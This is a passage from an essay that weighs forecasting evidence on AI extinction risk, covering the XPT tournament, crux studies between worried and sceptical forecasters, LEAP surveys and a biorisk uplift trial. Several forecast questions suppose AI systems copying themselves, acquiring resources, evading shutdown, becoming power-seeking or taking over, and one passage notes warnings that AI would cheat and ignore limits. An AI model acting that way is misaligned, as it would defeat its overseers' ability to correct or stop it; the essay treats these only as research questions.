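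This is compatible with the AI results, even though the AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters and gave more probability to the progress that occurred. The correlations were based on accuracy across all subjects and included everyone in the tournament, most of whom weren't AI experts. A superforecaster who did unusually well on the AI questions could also have been as unworried as the other superforecasters.

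Mixing subjects could easily hide a connection between worry and accuracy on AI. Suppose the correlation between the two is 0.4, while worry has no connection with accuracy on anything else. If the four AI outcomes in the table were the only AI questions among the 38, and performance on each question varied independently, the correlation with the overall score would be

0.4 × √(4 ÷ 38) ≈ 0.13

If ten of the 38 questions were about AI, the result would be about 0.21. The result could be lower than either figure if people who expected rapid progress in AI also tended to expect it in climate technology, because their errors on climate would offset some of their accuracy on AI.

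A sample of 169 is too small to detect such weak correlations reliably. At the usual 5% significance threshold, it has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.21, but only about a 40% chance for one of 0.13. The tournament could therefore have missed a moderate link between worry and accuracy on AI.

The tournament was much less likely to miss a strong link between worry and general forecasting skill. If half of the variation in people's scores was luck, a correlation of 0.4 between skill and worry, in either direction, would have appeared as about 0.28 in the scores, and the tournament would have had a better than 95% chance of detecting it. The difference between superforecasters and experts gives some support to the claim that good forecasters aren't worried about AI, but the scores within this tournament don't.

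However, everyone in the tournament was fairly good at forecasting compared with the public, so the result doesn't show that a very poor forecaster's estimate of extinction risk is as credible as a good one's.

The lack of correlation also doesn't prove that skill fails to transfer. FRI tested whether accurate people gave higher or lower estimates of risk, but it couldn't test whether their estimates were better. Suppose the most reasonable estimate of extinction risk is 1%. Half of the poor forecasters might say 0.1% and half 10%, while good forecasters all say about 1%. Skill would then transfer perfectly, but accuracy would not correlate with the logarithm of people's estimates. A sign of this would be accurate people agreeing with each other more closely than inaccurate people do, although they could also agree because they share a mistake.

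### Counting only the AI questions

Someone deciding whom to trust about AI might reasonably ignore the questions about hydrogen and look only at the AI results. On the four AI outcomes in the table, the AI experts gave between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, the product of these ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of about 65.

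But the four results are far from independent. Language models improved faster than most people expected, and the same advances helped them with school-level mathematics, academic questions and long texts. If the results amount to a single surprise, the factor is closer to 3.

Comparing individual experts on the AI questions alone would be even harder. With about 30 AI experts, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.5 or higher. Even a clear result would mainly concern the speed of AI progress.

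So the AI scores are a reason to give the experts' next forecasts of AI progress more weight than the superforecasters'. They are a much weaker reason to accept the experts' 3% estimate of extinction, since the superforecasters could agree with the experts about test scores and still think humans would keep control.

### People who are extreme only about the distant future

The tournament can also be read as counting against the people most worried about AI. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. These proponents also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

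Karger and colleagues think it would be puzzling if ideal reasoners argued for four months without converging. They say it is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where feedback was unlikely to embarrass them. On this account, worried people make forecasts for next year that are close to everyone else's because they know they could be proved wrong, but rely mainly on their prior beliefs when they forecast 2100.

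That may be true of some participants, but we'd also expect this pattern if the two sides disagree about something that hasn't happened yet. People who expect AI to escape human control don't usually expect it to do so while it is still much weaker than humans, so they can agree with sceptics about next year's systems and still disagree about systems that could take over. According to the tournament's report, as quoted by a commenter, the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. If their theories predict the same near future, this agreement can't be evidence for or against either theory.

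The lack of feedback also affects both sides. A sceptic who puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at one in a million is no more likely to be embarrassed next year than someone who puts it at 50%. If people are freer to indulge their prior beliefs about the distant future, very low estimates could come from a belief that the world never changes much, and very high ones from a belief that disaster is near.

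The finding about other people's forecasts is more awkward for the worried side. Someone who assumes that others share their fear may not have fully considered how many well-informed people have heard the same arguments and rejected them. This gives worried people a reason to look at those disagreements again, but it doesn't settle which side has the better arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute also reported that participants who gave higher risks for AI tended to give higher risks for biological threats and nuclear weapons. This suggests that some of the disagreement about AI comes from how dangerous people think the world is in general, rather than from what they know about AI. Worried people might answer that the risks are directly connected, because advanced AI could help someone make a pandemic or start a nuclear war. But a general sense that the world is safe could equally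 explain some of the sceptics' low estimates, so we can't use the correlation to decide which group to believe.

### The case for the lower estimates

Clancy tried to calculate whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that new biological knowledge might help someone engineer a devastating virus. The answer can depend heavily on which group a reader trusts. From the tournament's forecasts, he estimated that the experts' yearly risk of extinction from such dangers was 140 times the superforecasters'. With the experts' numbers, one version of his model implies that faster science is harmful if humanity's long-run future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare, and that threshold is vastly higher with the superforecasters' numbers.

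Clancy calls the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for this subject because they came from many people with forecasting track records who had access to experts and were rewarded for doing well. He leans towards the superforecasters' estimates, though he notes that the tournament had only 14 biosecurity experts, so a different sample of them could easily have had a different median. The near-term scores, which came out after he wrote, don't strengthen the case for his preference, because the two groups were about equally accurate and the more accurate participants weren't consistently less worried.

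Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict other participants' answers, favours the lower estimates. Superforecasters scored better than experts, and within each group the best scorers tended to give lower estimates. Hadshar reports that the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure had a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The five AI experts in the top fifth had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

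There is evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make more accurate short-range forecasts. If the same is true of long-range forecasts, these people's estimates deserve more weight. The experts' drop from 3% to 0.24% means that the experts who best understood other people's views gave estimates closer to the typical superforecaster's than to the typical expert's.

But Hadshar also reports that the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may know how other members think. That knowledge would help them win a reciprocal scoring prize, but it isn't evidence about AI.

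People who assume that others agree with them would produce the same pattern. Most participants were superforecasters, and most superforecasters gave low estimates. If everyone guesses that others share their view, a participant who puts the risk at 0.2% will be nearly right about the superforecasters, while one who puts it at 20% will be badly wrong. The finding that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts fits this explanation. A median of five experts could also change a great deal if one or two of them were replaced.

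Forecasters with good reciprocal scores, who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, were less worried about extinction, but forecasters who were accurate on near-term questions weren't. These findings could both be true. Suppose good reciprocal scores had a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy and −0.3 with worry, and accuracy was connected to worry only through them. The correlation between accuracy and worry would then be −0.09, which was probably too small for the tournament to detect. But a connection that weak would hardly justify choosing an estimate of 0.38% over one of 3%.

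Some forecasters outside the tournament have strong records and much higher estimates. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, Sempere's group, estimated, on average, a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe prevents very capable AI from being built. This isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe, because a takeover needn't kill anyone, but the different definitions don't easily explain such a large gap. A reader commenting on FRI's announcement noted that Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus had both done very well in a 2023 forecasting contest and both gave higher AI risks than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample and that the forecasters might have influenced each other.

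For some decisions, which group to trust matters less than it did for Clancy. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity. Both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on these threats, and the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. So a funder deciding where to put a little more money might get the same advice from both groups, but a government considering whether to halt AI development probably wouldn't.

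### What 2030 could add

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, and FRI plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on extinction from those who did well over two or three. These questions cover subjects such as American spending on computer research, employment in rich countries and global temperatures, so the results could show more clearly who is good at forecasting slow changes.

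One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.1 to 1, because both groups thought he was unlikely to say it.

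## How far AI progress would change estimates of catastrophe

Researchers can find out now whether people think AI progress bears on the risk of catastrophe by asking them to estimate that risk twice, first supposing that a near-term question about AI resolves yes and then supposing that it resolves no. If someone gives the same estimate both times, they don't consider the outcome evidence about the risk, although the outcome might still affect how much they trust whoever predicted it.

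Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 30% chance that testers will catch AI systems doing something dangerous by 2030. If that happens, they would raise their estimate to 30%. This also settles what they should believe if it doesn't happen, because the two estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, have to average out to the 20% they believe today. Their estimate after a no is therefore

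(20% − 0.3 × 30%) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 15.7%

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and thinks a question about AI progress has a 30% chance of resolving yes. A yes would raise their estimate by 10 percentage points and a no would lower it by 4.3, so the expected movement is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.3, or about 6 points. A more shocking event can be less informative if it is unlikely. If the same person would raise their estimate to 60% after some disaster but gives the disaster only a 1% chance, the expected movement is 0.8 points.

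Percentage points are a poor measure for people who think the risk is tiny. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk, but it is a smaller change in percentage points than going from 15% to 18%. FRI's researchers therefore use the logarithmic scoring rule. They calculate how much a person expects their score on the catastrophe question to improve once they know the answer to the near-term question, and express this as a share of the improvement expected from knowing whether the catastrophe will happen. In the example, the expected score improves from −0.500 to −0.488, where 0 is perfect, so the near-term question has about 2.5% of the maximum information value.

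### What 22 people said would change their minds

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, used this method with 11 worried participants, whose final median estimate was 20%, and 11 sceptics, whose final median estimate was 0.12%. The gap is this large partly because FRI chose sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and looked for worried participants who were likely to say more than 10%. Several of the worried participants also had strong public records on short-range forecasts, so the two groups did not divide into good and bad forecasters.

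The participants spent eight weeks arguing on a forum and in one-to-one video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. Participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. Participants then spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four.

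The study defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps the world's population below 1 million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The table shows how some of the answers would affect people's estimates of this risk. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row aren't always exactly consistent with each other.

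| What might happen by 2030 | Worried: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no | Share of maximum information value, worried / sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a milestone in coding | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% | 0.48% / 0% |
| AI solves new mathematics problems | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 0.29% / 0% |
| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 21% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% | 0% / 0% |
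| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
| Experts chosen by the worried side agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 1.51% / 0.01% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2.43% / 0% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% | 0.43% / 1.15% |

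Progress in capabilities was a weak crux. Both groups thought the coding milestone more likely than not, and the median sceptic's risk estimate was the same whether or not AI reached it. The worried participants would have been somewhat reassured if AI had missed it, but the median worried participant would, if anything, have been slightly less worried if AI had succeeded in mathematics than if it had failed. Economic growth mattered even less, since learning whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year or more until 2030 would not have changed the median participant's risk estimate on either side.

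Evidence about alignment had a much larger effect on the worried group, who mostly assumed powerful AI would arrive but were unsure whether anyone could control it. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously. If testers found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, the median sceptic would become ten times as worried, though they gave that finding only a 1% chance.

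### Why the best shared question closes only 5% of the gap

That question about dangerous abilities was also the one most likely to bring the two groups closer together. The answer would be yes if METR, which tests AI models for such abilities, or a similar organisation found them by the end of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues compared all 121 possible pairs of one worried participant and one sceptic. In the middle pair, the worried participant is called Yael and the sceptic Blake, both pseudonyms.

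| METR's finding | Probability | Yael's risk estimate | Blake's risk estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| AI has these abilities | 22% | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| AI doesn't have them | 78% | 19.4% | 0.20% | 19.2 |

The 22% is a compromise between Yael's estimate of 31.5% and Blake's of 15%. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, so learning the answer should narrow the original 22.7-point gap by about 1 point. On the study's logarithmic measure, learning the answer closes about 5% of the disagreement.

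If METR found the dangerous abilities, the gap between Yael's and Blake's estimates would widen in percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only barely more. If years passed without such a finding, the gap would narrow because Yael would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues found the same pattern in the medians. So even the best shared crux wouldn't usually lead both sides to move toward each other.

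The 5% figure is low partly for mathematical reasons. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there's more than a 10% chance that they'll later put it above 1%, because that possibility alone would imply a risk of more than 0.1%. In their summary of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that no single question is likely to resolve a large disagreement, since people would already disagree less if one could. They didn't ask how people would react to several surprises together, which might have a much larger effect.

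The answers to some questions would push people further apart. The strongest example was whether prominent alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. Such a change would greatly affect the worried group and leave most sceptics unmoved. One sceptic said that these researchers think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them when they changed their minds. Each group's most informative question about 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their views.

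Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably expected people whose reasoning they trusted to change their minds only if good new evidence had appeared, and weren't planning to defer to them. A superforecaster's change of mind would matter a great deal to the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters themselves, but less to the worried group, which makes it harder for a track record to settle the dispute.

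### Agreement about powerful AI

The two groups had very similar expectations about one of the most important capability questions, whether powerful AI would exist by 2100. The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median worried participant put it at 88%. Their risk estimates still differed by a factor of about 170.

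If we assume that an AI catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's risk estimate by its estimate for powerful AI gives a rough estimate of the risk if powerful AI arrives. This is about 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics, so the estimates still differ by a factor of about 170. Proof that powerful AI was coming would therefore barely affect the disagreement. The groups also disagreed when the question did not require extinction. The median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 was 32% in the worried group and 1% among the sceptics.

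However, the groups disagreed about what would follow once powerful AI existed. The median sceptic thought there was a 20% chance that people would develop it by 2100 without deploying it widely, compared with 4% for the worried group. Sceptics also expected some important tasks to keep requiring humans, and thought AI would take longer to master physical work. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said this would never happen.

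Part of the disagreement was about timing. Participants estimated the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. The medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. But the worried group put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 35%, while the sceptics put it at 7.6%. One sceptic said his view of the risk would differ substantially if the question were about the 22nd century or later.

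This means capability forecasts could change the sceptics' minds. If they think the risk is low this century because AI will develop slowly, faster progress should raise their estimates. Yet they said most of the capability results they considered would hardly change these estimates. They may have expected some of these results already, or thought them too far from what AI would need to wipe out humanity. Their median probability that a robot could assemble a complicated model car by 2030 was 5%, so this would surprise most of them. But their median risk estimate was only 0.20% if it happened, compared with 0.12% if it didn't.

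Even a dramatic change in what AI can do wouldn't necessarily make people more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The median worried participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference.

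For the worried group, the question about growth from AI was more informative than any question about 2030, with 8.9% of the maximum information value. But if that growth happened, six of them would become less worried and five more worried. Forecasters who would become less worried argued that people must be able to control AI if it is that useful. Others thought that AI capable of producing so much growth could also become dangerous. Two forecasters could therefore both predict the growth correctly and then revise their risk estimates in opposite directions.

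### Looking for more informative questions

The participants in the 2023 project may not have thought of the best questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better ones by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each person which plausible events would significantly change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. As in the XPT, extinction meant a population below 5,000.

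The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view of the risk. Seven were official superforecasters, and the eighth had a comparable record. The researchers then compared 13 of the new questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions.

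Among questions resolving in 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025, meaning a difference this large would be unlikely if the two kinds of question were equally informative). The new questions resolving between 2050 and 2070 were 11 times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The table shows the five most informative questions of each kind.

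| New questions | Share of maximum information value | Popular questions | Share of maximum information value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response fails (by 2050) | 6.34% | Success of an effort to align superintelligence | 0.28% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic freedoms (by 2030) | 3.55% | A long-running bet on whether AI can pass for human in conversation | 0.27% |
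| Revenue from deep learning (by 2030) | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI (by 2050) | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction are feasible (by 2030) | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

The question about basic freedoms would resolve yes if, for example, AI systems in some country froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. For these eight forecasters, this question was about 25 times as informative as the question of whether machines would match human intelligence.

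The results suggest that someone could build an excellent track record on public forecasting sites while answering few questions that would change people's views of extinction risk. About 48% of the AI questions from these sites concerned the acceleration of AI, compared with 12% on alignment and 7% on harm from AI. The sites aren't at fault, since they don't choose questions to inform views of extinction risk. Some measures of progress are informative, though, as the result for deep learning revenue shows.

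With only eight forecasters, the averages could depend heavily on one or two people. These forecasters were fairly sceptical about AI extinction. The experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed put the chance of extinction at 17% on average, and tended to care more about advanced capabilities and whether anyone had succeeded in aligning AI. Everyone in the study was either a worried expert or a relatively sceptical superforecaster, so the study can't show whether the two groups preferred different questions because of their views on risk or because of their training.

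A question can be nine times as informative as a popular one and still have little information value. Even the best question about 2030 had only 3.55% of the maximum. Its answer would probably be a useful early warning, but most of the uncertainty about extinction would remain.

### Predicted and actual changes of mind

Both studies rely on people to predict how they would react to events that haven't happened, and there is little evidence about how well anyone can do this. In the 2023 project, participants sometimes gave very different answers when they had more time to think. One question was about two separate incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes, the median worried participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. After about an hour on a second version of the question, the median was 17%, lower than the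 median if the incidents didn't happen. On the second version, one worried participant answered 90% and another 6%.

The participants' actual changes of mind also differed from their predictions. Worried participants often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates. The project ran for two months just after GPT-4 came out, when regulators and the public were starting to pay attention to the dangers of AI. In that time, six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of the policy response, including one who went from 60% to 30%.

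The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% at a time of rapid AI progress, while the sceptics' median rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. A visible advance in capabilities can therefore make some people less worried if it alarms governments into acting. The group was too small, and the period too short, to show how common this reaction is. But the reaction illustrates why an accurate forecast of AI progress doesn't determine how the forecaster's estimate of risk should change, since the forecaster would also need to foresee how society would respond.

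### When progress outpaced expectations

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, FRI asked the panel how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) compares the two sets of answers.

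| Group | Average in summer 2025 | Average in spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The comparison includes 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The superforecasters changed their answers about twice as much as the experts did, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. Of all respondents, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer. But the level that superforecasters most often rated likeliest rose from 7, a technology of the decade, to 8, a technology of the century.

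Even the updated forecasts of near-term progress were probably too low. Participants predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which nearly matched both forecasts with more than seven months of the year left.

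Despite the report's title, its before-and-after comparison covers AI's impact, not the date of AGI. In 2026 the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The report gives no earlier forecasts of that date from the same people, so it doesn't show how far their AGI timelines moved.

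It also gives no estimates of catastrophe. The scale measures how important a technology is, and AI could reach level 10 by curing most diseases or by wiping out humanity. In the 2026 survey, about 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The rise in expected impact therefore doesn't imply a rise in expected danger.

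Faster progress alone might not worry superforecasters much. In the survey that followed the XPT, their median estimate of extinction risk rose only to 1% when they assumed AGI would exist by 2070. But the two surveys define AGI differently and didn't necessarily include the same people, so this is a guess about what superforecasters would say now.

A better test would be to ask the same people for their estimates of catastrophe before and after AI progress surprises them. The 2023 project asked twice, but only about two months apart. LEAP could run the test over several years by repeating a question about extinction alongside its questions about capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a related check for 2030, when many of their questions resolve and researchers can see whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would.

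## Forecasts of AI harm and misbehaviour that can already be checked

Most questions about catastrophe won't resolve for decades, but some forecasts of smaller harms could be checked in 2025 and 2026. Forecasters predicted how dangerous OpenAI would judge its own models to be, and how much AI would help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Researchers had also warned for years that AI systems would cheat, hide what they were doing and ignore the limits people set, and some of those warnings can now be compared with what happened.

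### One survey about benchmarks and risks

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, 421 people took a survey about what AI would be like by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the questions, which covered benchmarks, danger ratings, company revenue and public opinion. Epoch AI later analysed the answers.

AI Digest ran the survey and found most respondents through its newsletter and social media posts, so they weren't typical of the public or of AI researchers. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, above 10%. The results therefore mainly show how accurately people who are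 worried about AI forecast its progress and effects.

| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
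| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but the near-perfect one for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The median forecast before the announcement was below the 24% that o3 scored, and the median afterwards was somewhat above the final result. These errors offset each other, giving a combined median of 40%.

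Some of the misses are also partly due to outdated Cybench and revenue figures in the survey. It gave the best Cybench score as 35%, although a US government institute had already measured 45%. For revenue, Epoch AI estimates that if respondents had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and applied the fastest growth that many of them had in mind, they would have forecast about $19 billion, which is still far too low.

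Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. For RE-Bench, 87% of the ranges contained it, so they were slightly too wide. For revenue, only 58% did, so respondents judged their own uncertainty less well on AI's effects in the world than on benchmarks.

The questions about danger used OpenAI's framework for rating its models as low, medium, high or critical in several risk areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same rise in autonomy, which covers a model's ability to improve itself or avoid being shut down. Both happened within a few months. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but Epoch AI counts that as having happened too.

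The Brier scores for these three forecasts are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by saying 50% each time. But how the last question should resolve is disputable. OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote the following month that the question would have to resolve as ambiguous. Without it, the average is 0.14, which is respectable. Whether these worried forecasters look good or bad at forecasting danger therefore depends on how that one question is resolved.

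Three questions provide little evidence. All three ratings went up, so someone who assumed that every danger rating would rise would have beaten someone who thought carefully about each. The questions were also about what OpenAI would report, and a company can change its tests or categories. A fourth question, about AI's ability to persuade people, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category. A rating also describes what a model could help someone do, so the forecasts could come true without anyone being harmed.

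The survey is more useful for checking whether people's long-run beliefs were related to their short-run accuracy. Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. The second group predicted benchmark results slightly more accurately, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39). Binksmith and colleagues had asked about both timelines and worry so that they could compare respondents on each, but this comparison used only timelines.

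In the results of the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecasters were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. Kokotajlo's colleagues write that this would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030. The inference is naive because the people who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well. Someone can expect a test score to rise quickly and also think that the test is weak evidence of how close human-level AI is.

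A second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026, asked about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its forecasts are for the end of 2026, so there are no results yet. An early hint comes from Ajeya Cotra, who placed third in the first survey. In January she forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In February she published a post titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

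### Forecasts of biological risk

Forecasters have looked more closely at whether AI could help someone cause an epidemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert said 0.3%.

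The experts also said how their estimates would change if AI reached various abilities. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested it in April 2025.

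The result came earlier than the experts had forecast, and they had estimated in advance how much it would raise the risk. By those estimates, it should have made their assessment of the risk five times as high. They also thought that precautions would remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median risk estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to evade and the companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

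An AI model that scores well on a written test may not be able to help a beginner in a laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described studies of the subject as early, often speculative, and limited in their methods. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used a randomised trial to test directly whether AI models help beginners. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

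The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. People with AI got further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty includes no benefit. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

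Seventy-seven forecasters predicted these results before anyone knew them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column of the table shows each group's forecast for success with AI divided by its forecast for success without it.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Ratio |
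|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and virologists were furthest away. With only 17 virologists, though, the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. The virologists may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner.

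But the ranking depends on what one wants to know. For the danger from AI, the important number is how much it adds to what a beginner could do without it. The virologists' medians imply the smallest effect, which is closest to both the observed ratio and the pooled estimate of 1.4. The trial had too few successes to settle this, only nine in total. The true ratio could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes all three groups' forecasts. The trial does clearly show that the forecasters overestimated how often beginners with AI would succeed. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 would have succeeded.

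Together, the two studies suggest that forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help people do virology. The trial suggests that the worried forecasters were too worried, at least about mid-2025 models, although the test results alone would have implied they weren't worried enough. OpenAI later gave a newer model a high rating, which doesn't contradict the trial, since newer models may help more. The forecasters expected only a small change, though. Their median forecasts for success with AI were 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

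Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028. Theirs is one of the few studies to compare accuracy on a question about harm with a risk estimate for the same kind of harm. The median estimate was 0.3% among all 77 forecasters and 0.18% among the 15 who had predicted the trial best. That slightly favours the less worried forecasters, but the two groups' answers overlapped almost completely. Ten of the 15 were also superforecasters, who may have given lower estimates for reasons unrelated to the trial.

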